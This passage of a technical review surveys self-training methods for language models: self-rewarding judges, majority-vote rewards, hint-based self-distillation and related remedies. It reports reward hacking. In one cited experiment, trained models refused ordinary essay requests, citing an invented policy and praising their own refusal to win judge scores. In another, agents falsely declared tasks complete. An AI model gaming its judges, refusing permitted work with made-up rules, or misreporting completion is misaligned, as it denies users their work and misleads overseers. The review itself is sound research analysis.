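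Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so repeated selection can make a model wordier. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested a version of self-rewarding that controls for length, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 35.5%, even though its average answer grew by only about 6%.

The main proposal in that paper is to train the model to judge answers better, as well as to write them. The model compares its own judgements, and in the first two of four rounds, DPO trains it on both the preferred judgements and the preferred answers.

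### A recent system with safeguards

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. To limit length bias, the program counts only comparisons between answers that differ in length by less than 20%, and it gives a shorter winner slightly more credit.

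The model also earns a reward for its judging. Each verdict gets +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers and −1 if it contradicts that ranking. This works much like a majority vote among verdicts and has the same weakness of rewarding consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that always preferred the more flattering answer could earn the full reward.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. Every row starts from Qwen3-8B.

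| Training | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| SERL without the reward for judging | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| SERL without swapping the order | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Full SERL | 59.9 | 69.9 |

Ou and colleagues tested Self-Rewarding without the human examples it normally starts from, so that no method would receive outside information. The result is therefore not a fair test of the original method. The slight decline suggests that those examples matter, at least for this model.

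SERL's length control and order swapping addressed problems that arose from the model judging its own answers. Without length control, the average summary quickly grew to more than 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 when the control was on. Without order swapping, the judge developed a preference for whichever answer came second.

The results don't show that the method is stable over long runs. The gains came within 48 training steps, whereas many of the majority-vote runs that eventually collapsed were still improving after several hundred steps.

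### Training against a judge and checking with a stronger one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer training with judges separate from the models being trained. The researchers treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true scores and taught smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used the Qwen3 models as judges to train three other models by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. After training, gpt-oss-120b scored the three models' answers.

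Training with judges that didn't reason led to ordinary reward hacking. The trained models eventually earned close to 9 from the judge they had trained against, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it.

Judges trained to reason from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, since the stronger model's scores also became very high. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did not have this effect.

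| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b beforehand | Score from gpt-oss-120b after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, with the examples | 89.3 | High |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, multiplied by 100. The second and fourth judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on ordinary answers but had opposite effects in training. A test on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show how a judge will perform once a model is being trained to score highly with it.

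Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring Llama-3.1-8B model's output and found that it no longer did what users asked. It refused a request for an essay on personal habits, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and added text praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The scoring prompt already warned against manipulative answers, and adding more warnings didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from giving such answers high marks.

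These judges were fixed and separate from the models being trained, so the experiment doesn't directly test self-rewarding. A self-judge changes during training, so it might become better at detecting such tricks or easier to fool.

### Majority votes and correct answers as filters for training a judge

In one case, majority votes produced a better judge than correct answers did. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), to compare answers to questions about pictures. They repeated the following process for four rounds.

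For questions with short answers, the model wrote 16 answers. The program took the most common one as the better answer, provided at least five of the 16 agreed on it, and picked a different answer at random as the worse one. For captions and other long answers, the model made the worse version itself by inserting errors, such as a wrong colour or number. The model then judged each pair in both orders. Training used the model's reasoning and verdict only when the model chose the supposedly better answer both times.

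The judge's average accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such comparisons, rose from 38% to 54%, roughly matching that of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. On a second benchmark, its accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%, and the judge's judgement of safety barely changed.

Lin and colleagues also tried using the datasets' correct answers, instead of a vote, to choose the better answer. Voting did 8.6% and 9.5% better on average on the two parts of the benchmarks where short answers matter most, partly because more examples passed the filter with voting. When they cut the voting data to the same size, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

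For the rest, they suggest that a judge can choose the correct answer for bad reasons, such as its style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee good reasoning to learn from. This is also true of majority answers, so it doesn't explain why voting did better. The difficulty of the questions may be a better explanation. Requiring five matching samples removes many of the hardest questions, and the paper describes no such requirement for the pairs built from correct answers. When the model can't solve a question, a verdict for the correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess backed by weak reasoning.

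The judge's verdict also filters out some wrong votes. If the vote picks 96 but the judge prefers 108 in either order of presentation, the program discards the pair. A wrong majority answer is kept only if the judge prefers it in both orders. The result is therefore evidence for combining votes with verdicts, not for voting alone, and it concerns training a judge rather than training a model to answer questions.

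### Errors that repeat across questions

When majority voting selects wrong answers to different questions, the mistakes are often unrelated, but a model that judges answers applies the same biases to every question. If it scores confident or long answers higher, it does so in mathematics, medical advice and poetry, so the errors follow the same pattern across subjects.

Even a slight preference in the judge adds up over many comparisons. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer one 60% of the time. The training data then contains about 600 pairs that favour the longer answer and 400 that favour the shorter one, an imbalance of 200. If the judge picked at random, the imbalance would typically be about 30, in either direction. Africa and Mani's proposition about choosing the top-scored answer applies here too.

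Voting, like self-judging, can reward the same answer on every question, as it did in models that learned to answer 1 to everything. A judge, unlike a vote count, can mark down an answer for being absurd. But the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment show that a judge can also reward the same useless response to every request.

### Benchmarks scored by another model

Most of the reported gains from self-judging on open-ended tasks were measured on benchmarks where another language model picks the better answer. These benchmarks can test whether an improvement holds up under a judge other than the one used in training, and they showed that it did not for the models trained against judges that don't reason. Adjusting for length also makes it less likely that a gain comes only from longer answers.

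However, a win rate doesn't show why the evaluator favored one answer over another. GPT-4o evaluated the stories in Ou and colleagues' tests. It gave SERL's stories a 74% win rate against its own, so self-preference can't explain that result. But it also gave the original Qwen3-8B an 81% win rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without human readers, it is hard to tell whether the small model wrote better stories or GPT-4o favored its style. Ou and colleagues confirmed some of their results on summaries with GPT-4 Turbo, but it comes from the same company as GPT-4o and may have similar biases.

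Agreement between judges is weak evidence that answers are good if the same trick works on both judges. Liu and colleagues tested their Llama model that refuses requests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different prompts, on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compares pairs, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Chen and colleagues cite a simpler case, in which a model that always gave the same output achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks.

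These scores can't replace known correct answers or, when there are none, human ratings. Even a little human checking can help. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found what both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had missed.

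## Trials of giving the correct answer as a hint

A developer who knows the correct answer to a training question can show it to the model as a hint while the model writes its reasoning, then remove the hint from the prompt and train the model on that reasoning. The model still writes its own training data, but a wrong answer can no longer become the label just because the model gives it often. In trials, hints raised accuracy with little computation, but much of the gain sometimes also appeared when the model made its own hints or had none.

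### Three uses of one correct answer

In the restaurant example, five of the eight solutions reach 96 and three reach the correct answer, 108. A developer who knows the correct answer can use it in three ways:

- Discard the wrong samples and fine-tune the model on the three solutions that reach 108.
- Reward the right samples, so that GRPO makes them more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
- Add a line to the prompt that gives the answer as 108, and have the model write a new solution. Fine-tuning then pairs this solution with the original question, without the added line.

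If all eight samples reach 96, discarding them leaves nothing to train on, and rewarding has no effect because all the rewards are equal. With the hint, the model can write a solution that adds the missing 12 dollars, which is the price of the appetizer plus a 20% tip. Of the three methods, only hinting can produce training data for a question that the model never gets right by itself.

The hint can also produce bad data. The model might calculate 96, then add a made-up service charge of 12 dollars to reach 108. A program that checks only the final answer would accept both this solution and the sound one.

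### STaR and the loss of hard questions

Zelikman and colleagues introduced this use of hints in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, first tried each question without a hint, and the researchers kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for the reasoning again. They then removed the hints, fine-tuned the original model on both kinds of solution, and repeated the process with the improved model.

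On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 68.8% accuracy without hints and 72.5% with them. Hints raised the share of training questions for which the model produced a usable solution from about 70% to 87%. On GSM8K, hints raised that share only from about 25% to 29%, and accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. A hint helps only if the model can work out steps that lead from the question to the answer, which GPT-J rarely could in multi-step arithmetic.

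Without hints, hard questions tend to drop out of self-generated data. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Better, Faster* on MedQA, a set of medical questions. They sampled ten solutions per question and kept only the correct ones. Even the largest model they tested this way, Qwen2.5-7B, produced no correct solution for more than 500 of about 8,300 questions, and most of the training data came from easy ones. Majority voting instead keeps hard questions in the data with wrong labels.

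Zhong and colleagues recover some of these questions from failed attempts. Their program looks for a step where the model had reached the correct answer before going wrong, cuts the solution there, and has the model answer immediately. The program skips any question for which the correct answer never appears in an attempt, although a hint would help most on those questions.

### Using the hinted model as a teacher

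In 2026, many researchers turned to on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher sees the hint. "On-policy" means that the student, not the teacher, writes the attempts used for training.

The student first writes an attempt $\hat y$ at question $x$. The teacher then reads the attempt together with a hint $y^*$, usually a full worked solution, and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training minimises the average difference:

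$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\,|\,x, y^*, \hat y_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\,|\,x, \hat y_{<n})\big)$$

$p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $\hat y_{<n}$ is the attempt up to position $n$. Only the student's parameters change. In the original method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, and a cap limits how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss.

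Suppose the student has written that the tip is 20% of some amount and must now give that amount. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to 80 dollars, the cost of the main dishes, and 0.2 to 90 dollars, the full bill. The teacher, which is given the correct solution, assigns 0.1 to 80 and 0.8 to 90. Training raises the student's probability for 90 and lowers it for 80 at the point where the mistake occurs. A GRPO reward would only mark the whole attempt as wrong.

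*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the research up to August 2026. According to the review, Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the method, used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. The method matched or beat GRPO in mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 41.1% by the end of training. In one measurement, each training step took almost twice as long as a GRPO step, so the method saves less compute than the token counts suggest.

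### Hints compared with votes and rewards

No published study appears to compare correct answers as hints with both majority voting and selection by a judge. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) came closest in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, but they left out the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 83 AMC problems and used both majority votes and correct answers in each of the three ways described above. The hint was a complete solution. For majority voting, it was the solution with the highest average log-probability among those that reached the most common of 32 answers.

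The table shows pass@1 on the same AMC problems after training, in percent. The original model scored 66.0%.

| Use of the label | Majority vote | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on matching solutions | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| Reward matching solutions | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| Show the teacher a matching solution | 76.5 | 76.9 |

On this test, how training used the label mattered more than whether the label came from a vote or an answer key. Training with hints took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Training with rewards based on correct answers eventually reached 79.6%, but took 19.2 hours, and its lead over training with voted hints was not statistically significant. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, which were not in the training data, training with these rewards did no better on average than training with either kind of hint.

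Using correct answers as hints, instead of majority-voted ones, helped more when the majority vote was less reliable. The original model's majority vote was right on 83% of the AMC problems but only 62% of the GPQA questions. After training on GPQA, the model scored 54.6% with majority-voted hints and 62.5% with correct ones.

Gkountouras and colleagues also examined 1,493 individual results from several models and tests. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points on average where the most common original answer was right but had less than half of the votes. In the 338 cases where a wrong answer led with less than half of the votes, accuracy still rose by 2.6 points. It fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half of the votes, but there were only 41 such cases.

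The study doesn't test the main advantage of hinting. Its "correct" hints were the model's own solutions, which the researchers found by sampling up to 512 times per question and checking the final answers. Questions the model never solved in those attempts had no correct hint.

Li, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), with questions outside the test sets. They also used complete solutions as voted hints, but trained only on attempts that disagreed with the vote. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason at length first in a "thinking" mode.

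| Training | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| TTRL | 43.5 | 77.0 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 45.4 | 76.9 |
| Correct solutions as hints | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| Voted solutions as hints | 54.3 | 78.0 |

It would be surprising if voted hints were really better than correct ones, since 13.3% of a sample of voted answers were wrong. The method with voted hints also allowed the student's attempts to be four times as long, and it concentrated training on the attempts most likely to contain mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and they reported the best checkpoint for both kinds of hint. TTRL may also have needed more training than these short runs allowed.

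Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) reimplemented both methods in *On-Policy Self-Training*, using two small Gemma 4 models with and without thinking, and got the opposite ranking. Correct hints beat voted ones in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points on average across the benchmarks. Voted hints can therefore recover much of the benefit of correct ones, but the evidence doesn't support preferring them when correct answers are available.

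### How much of the solution to show

A hint can be anything from a bare answer to a full solution. Robert and Qader conclude that the bare final answer transfers worst to a student that won't have it later, and that plans and partial hints transfer better. They argue that a good hint is something the student could work out for itself at test time. For the restaurant question, such a hint would be "include every item before working out the tip" rather than "108".

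Robert and Qader's most striking evidence comes from a comparison by Yu and colleagues on C-Eval, a set of Chinese-language exam questions. The student scored 59.5% when the teacher saw only the final answer, 63.0% when it saw no hint, and 71.3% when it saw hints for each step without the calculations. But in that experiment a strong model taught a weaker one. Another study found that when a model taught itself, seeing only the final answer left it almost unchanged. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the literature only partly supports their ranking.

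They also describe a test of self-distillation by Kara and Ersoy, in which the best hint was a corrected copy of the student's attempt. A critic model kept the correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This hint beat a standard solution by 5.3 points, perhaps because nothing in it prompted the teacher to change steps that were already right. The method requires a critic that can find the mistakes.

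Research from September 2026 gives less support to the ranking. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that using the answer alone as a hint came within 0.2 points of using a full solution in its main runs. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested how much any hint adds. The researchers prepared six hints for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, all six ending in that problem's correct answer. They also trained models with no hint and with the answer to a different problem.

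The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on similar problems after 100 training steps.

| Hint | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.2 |
| Main steps in order | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 |

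More than half of the largest gain appeared without a hint, probably because the teacher was in thinking mode while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from the teacher even without extra information. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six kinds of hint. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, SmolLM3-3B was worse than before training both with and without hints, though the decline was smaller with the complete reasoning.

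The gains were largest on problems that Qwen had failed in all four direct attempts. But Qwen could already solve those problems 62% of the time in thinking mode, so training mostly gave it easier access to an ability it already had. This makes the result weaker evidence for using hints on hard questions.

Hints mattered much more when the teacher had no other advantage. Gkountouras and colleagues ran their teacher and student in the same mode, and a placeholder with no content raised AMC accuracy by only 0.6 points. The voted answer alone raised it by 3.5 points, a solution to a different problem by 3.9, and the full voted solution by 10.5. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, training with only the voted answer as a hint left the model less accurate than before. The teacher doesn't write out any reasoning in this method, so it may have difficulty using a bare answer to give useful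 feedback on each token.

*AVSD* (2026) compared full solutions, partial solutions and final answers as hints, and found that the best one varied by dataset. Combining the teacher's predictions from all three hints raised average mathematics scores over the strongest alternative by 2.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.1 for Qwen3-8B. The existing evidence therefore favours giving the teacher some reasoning, but it doesn't favour any one format.

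### Unsupported steps and lost doubt

A problem similar to the invented service charge can occur in self-distillation. Suppose the student has left out the appetizer and is about to state the total. The teacher has been given the correct answer, 108, so it may assign that number a high probability even though the student's steps lead to 96. The student can match the teacher by memorising the answer to that question, or by learning to state totals that its reasoning doesn't support.

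Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe the problem with a quantity from information theory:

$$I(y_t;\, y^* \,|\, x,\, y_{<t}) > 0$$

This means that the hint $y^*$ still provides information about the next token $y_t$ even given the question and the earlier tokens. Where that is true, training cannot make the student match the teacher exactly without the hint. They therefore train the student towards a blend of the two predictions, with less weight on the teacher when the two disagree strongly. This improved accuracy by up to 4.2% on science questions. The drawback is that the two can also disagree strongly because the student is making a mistake and the teacher is right.

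Checking only final answers doesn't reveal unsupported steps. Lin and colleagues also suspected this weakness in their judge's training data. Most trials of hints measured only final answers, so they don't show how often the trained models invented a justification.

Models trained with hints can also stop expressing doubt. A teacher that is given the answer is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so it lowers the probability of those words in the student's attempts. But a student without the answer may need them to catch its own errors. Robert and Qader cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which hints reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to a relative 17%, but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

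Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation and found it insufficient. Every kind of hint made words like "wait" and "check" less likely, whether the student answered directly or reasoned at length. Yet training on direct answers improved the student, while training on long reasoning made it worse. Weakening the training signal on those words barely changed how often the student used them. Something else about long reasoning must contribute to the damage, though the experiment also changed how much of each attempt the training covered.

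Even correct hints can cause sharpening. Another study in the review, by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, used a model's own correct solutions as hints. Qwen3-8B's single-sample accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 samples was correct fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A correct solution picked at random usually follows the model's most common method, so training reinforces that method and rarer correct methods disappear.

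### Agents that act on missing information

Unsupported steps do more harm when a model takes actions. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use other software over several turns. One task required the agent to fetch music recommendations and find the most frequent artist, and the teacher's hint named the right source. After training, without the hint, the agent logged in, read the playlists instead of the recommendations, declared the task complete before calculating anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. It had learned the teacher's confident, two-step routine without the information that made it work. In the worst case, agents trained this way performed worse than the untrained model.

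Their alternative keeps the hint in the prompt during training. If most attempts at a task fail, another model reads them along with a reference solution and writes a short instruction as the hint. The agent tries again with the hint, and GRPO trains it on the new attempts. The agent gets no hint at test time, but most of what it learned carries over. In 78% of the successful attempts they examined, only one turn depended heavily on the hint, so GRPO also reinforced many steps that the agent could have taken without it.

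Across three models and two benchmarks, average scores were 7% to 58% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO. This approach lets hints help with hard tasks without training the agent to imitate knowledge it lacks. It uses more outside help than STaR did, because another model writes the instructions.

### Hints that the model writes itself

Sick and colleagues used no outside answers. Given only a topic, such as abstract algebra, the model writes a question, some reasoning and an answer. It must then reach the same answer twice more, once in a fresh context and once after rewording the question. The program discards questions that the student already answers the same way every time. For the remaining questions, it uses the reasoning and answer as the teacher's hint.

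Without thinking, Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 37.5% to 47.7% after self-distillation on self-generated data, and to 49.6% on human-written questions and correct solutions. With thinking, the self-generated data did slightly better on average across the benchmarks than the human-written data. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their hints, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of correct answers.

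The researchers then turned off the checks and deliberately replaced some answers with wrong ones. The table shows MMLU accuracy, in percent.

| Answers replaced | Fine-tuning on the answers | Answers used in hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

Hints were much safer than fine-tuning, even with three quarters of the answers replaced. But training without hints reached 40.6% with the checks on, so the model may have gained little from the mostly wrong hints. Zhang and colleagues' result with answers to other problems fits this explanation.

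Deliberately wrong answers are also a mild test if they differ unpredictably between questions, because Wilson and colleagues found that such errors largely cancel out. A model's own mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern.

Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still enter their training data, because the checks compare the model's answers with each other. Suppose a model usually leaves out the appetizer. It can write the restaurant question with 96 as the answer, then reach 96 again in the fresh context and after rewording. If all of the student's attempts also give 96, the program discards the question as too easy. If seven of eight give 96, it keeps the question, and the teacher's hint pushes the one correct attempt towards the mistake. A correct answer from a source other than the model would prevent this.

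### Questions without a correct answer

Someone must know the correct answer to give it as a hint. Developers who train on new questions from users usually don't have the answers, and nobody has the answers to unsolved research problems. Requests for an essay, a translation or personal advice have many good answers, and showing the teacher one of them could teach the student to copy its style.

Hints can do only so much about bias because they require a correct answer. A correct answer can help when a user gives the wrong greatest common divisor, but none exists for how much to praise a user's poem. None of the seven methods that Africa and Mani tested on models with planted faults uses correct answers as hints, so their results don't show whether hints would reduce sycophancy or reward hacking.

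Developers can give the teacher information other than the correct answer. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which the teacher received a rubric with the criteria for a good answer. The student kept more variety in its reasoning, but accuracy improved only a little, and rubrics written by people worked much better than those written by a model. For programming, the teacher can be given error messages from running the code. One such method scored 48.8% on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Error messages, like correct answers, come from outside the model, but a rubric that the model writes for itself can contain the same biases as its answers.

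## Trials of other remedies

Developers who have no correct answers to give as hints can change how training uses the votes, check solutions with a program, or pay for a few correct labels. Most of these remedies raised accuracy in tests run by the people who proposed them, usually by preserving correct answers that the model already gave fairly often. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, changing how training uses the votes rarely helps. An outside check can help, but mainly in mathematics and logic, where a program can do it.

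### The window before a right answer disappears

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through TTRL. On the MATH-500 questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training, but almost never won by the final third. They call the brief early period in which the right answer can still compete, before it is permanently suppressed, the "extinction window". On MATH-500, this window covers the first third of training.

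The flip rate, which is how often the winner of the vote has changed recently, is used to detect the window. The winner changes often while two answers compete and stops changing once one of them dominates. Measuring the flip rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a low rate doesn't show whether the right answer won.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate and the majority share in three ways:

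- It makes smaller updates on contested questions. Suppose the winner in the restaurant example has changed in two of the last five votes, and 96 now has five of the eight samples. The update for that question then gets 56% of its normal weight.
- While the flip rate is above 30%, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the samples. The correct answer, 108, would qualify with three of eight, but so would an equally common wrong answer.
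- Once a contested question has settled, it skips most further updates on that question, so a wrong winner gains less.

Compared with plain TTRL, TTRL-Guard raised average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of between two and three questions out of 30.

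TTRL-Guard helped mostly by preventing losses. The share of MATH-500 questions on which Llama got clearly worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the share that Llama rarely solved at the start and still mostly failed at the end barely fell, from 36.4% to 35.2%. For the 7B model, that share rose slightly, from 20.2% to 22.0%. TTRL-Guard therefore does little for questions on which the model's underlying majority answer is wrong from the start.

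Lin, Kuai and colleagues also argue that TTRL harms performance on far more questions (21.6% across their main analysis) than it teaches the model to answer (0.7%). Their definitions exaggerate the contrast. A question counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so a rise from 30% to 100% doesn't count. The results for Llama with plain TTRL are also hard to reconcile with each other. The reported losses on individual questions imply a final accuracy of at most about 45% on MATH-500, but the reported accuracy is 52.1%, which may come from an earlier checkpoint.

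For many of the lost questions, the majority answer was correct at first. The theory of sharpening predicts that if the model trained on each question separately, it would settle on the correct answer to most of these. So updates for other questions probably did much of the damage, and adjusting the vote on one question can reduce that damage only indirectly.

### Rewarding novelty as well as agreement

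EVOL-RL, a method from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keeps the majority vote but gives more reward to solutions that reason in an unusual way. An embedding model turns each solution's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two solutions are. The novelty of solution $i$ is

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_i + m_i)$$

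where $\bar{s}_i$ is its average similarity to the other solutions on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to its closest match on either side. The program rescales novelty to $\tilde{u}_i$, which runs from 0 to 1 on each side, and sets the reward:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

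Every majority solution therefore scores higher than every minority solution. In the restaurant example, the five solutions that reach 96 still gain probability, and the three that reach 108 still lose it.

Novelty can change the direction of an update only when the majority share $s$ is very small or very large. If novelty is spread evenly, the average reward is $1.5s - 0.75$. When $s$ is below one sixth, the average is below −0.5, so the most novel minority solutions gain probability. When $s$ is above five sixths, the average is above 0.5, so the most repetitive majority solutions lose probability.

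EVOL-RL also rewards entropy, which keeps the model's word choices varied, and loosens the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 AIME 2024 problems without their answers and tested it on AIME 2025. In the table, pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 samples is right. Both columns are percentages.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
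|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9 | 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL without the looser limit | 8.1 | 31.1 |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 6.6 | 27.8 |

EVOL-RL's improvement over TTRL is unusually large here, partly because TTRL left the model slightly worse than before training. Across two models, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL led TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16.

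The novelty reward, the most distinctive part of the method, accounts for little of the single-sample gain in the table. It mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500, where removing it lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 16.1% to 11.1%.

The same additions also helped when the rewards came from correct answers, raising pass@1 by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025. Much of EVOL-RL's benefit therefore probably comes from better exploration in general rather than from repairing bad votes.

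EVOL-RL keeps more right answers available when the vote is wrong. Zhou and colleagues took the MATH-500 questions where the majority answer was wrong and measured how often at least one sample was right. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. A later vote or an outside checker could then select the right minority answer. But unless the vote is very scattered, EVOL-RL's reward still makes that answer less likely.

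### Discarding or weakening uncertain votes

*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes a simpler remedy, which is to discard weak votes and train only on questions where the model's samples mostly agree. A threshold of one half would exclude a vote in which 96 had two of eight samples, but it would still allow training on the original example, where 96 has five.

Filtering can make training more stable, as it did when Shafayat and colleagues kept only the DAPO problems with the largest majority shares. But filtering can't correct wrong labels, and the ones that remain are those backed by the largest majorities.

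A filter can also throw away useful training. In Gkountouras and colleagues' results on voted hints, accuracy rose on average when the leading answer had less than half of the votes, whether it was right or wrong, and fell when a wrong answer had at least half. A threshold of one half would have removed both groups that improved and kept the one that got worse. These results suggest that a weak vote isn't always harmful, though rewards may have different effects from hints.

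*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* keeps the weak votes but tries to make their updates gentler. Its method, PC-Dr.DPO, builds eight preference pairs per question and gives pair $i$ a weight

$$w_i \propto \nu_i^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the majority share and $\nu_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model already favours the preferred answer in the pair, compared with the reference model. Suppose two pairs have values of 0.6 and 0.4. With a majority share of 90%, their weights are 56% and 44%. With a share of 25%, they are 69% and 31%. The weaker vote shifts weight to the pair that the model already gets "right" according to the vote, which needs less correction. If both pairs push in the same direction, this makes the update about 6% smaller.

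The reweighting has no effect at the start of each round, because the reference is the model from the previous round and every pair therefore begins with a value of 0.5 and equal weight. The weights diverge only as the model moves away from the reference. This suggests that the intervention is fairly mild, although replacing the adjustable weights with a fixed setting reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on AMC from 45.8% to 42.0%.

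PC-Dr.DPO has two other parts. It favours the answer whose solutions have gained the most probability since the previous version of the model, rather than simply counting votes. It also stores the solutions to any question on which all the samples agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it would also preserve a wrong answer that all the samples had agreed on.

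PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but two of those 24 were AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed. Its clearest success was on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 45.3% after training, compared with 39.5% before training and 10.9% with plain TTRL.

The method targets votes that sampling noise could overturn. The paper distinguishes these from votes whose underlying majority is wrong, and concludes that wrong majorities generally can't be identified or corrected without outside supervision. In principle, a method without such supervision could still correct some of them through lucky votes or improvement on related questions, but it provides no reliable way to identify which ones need correcting.

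### Weighting votes by running code

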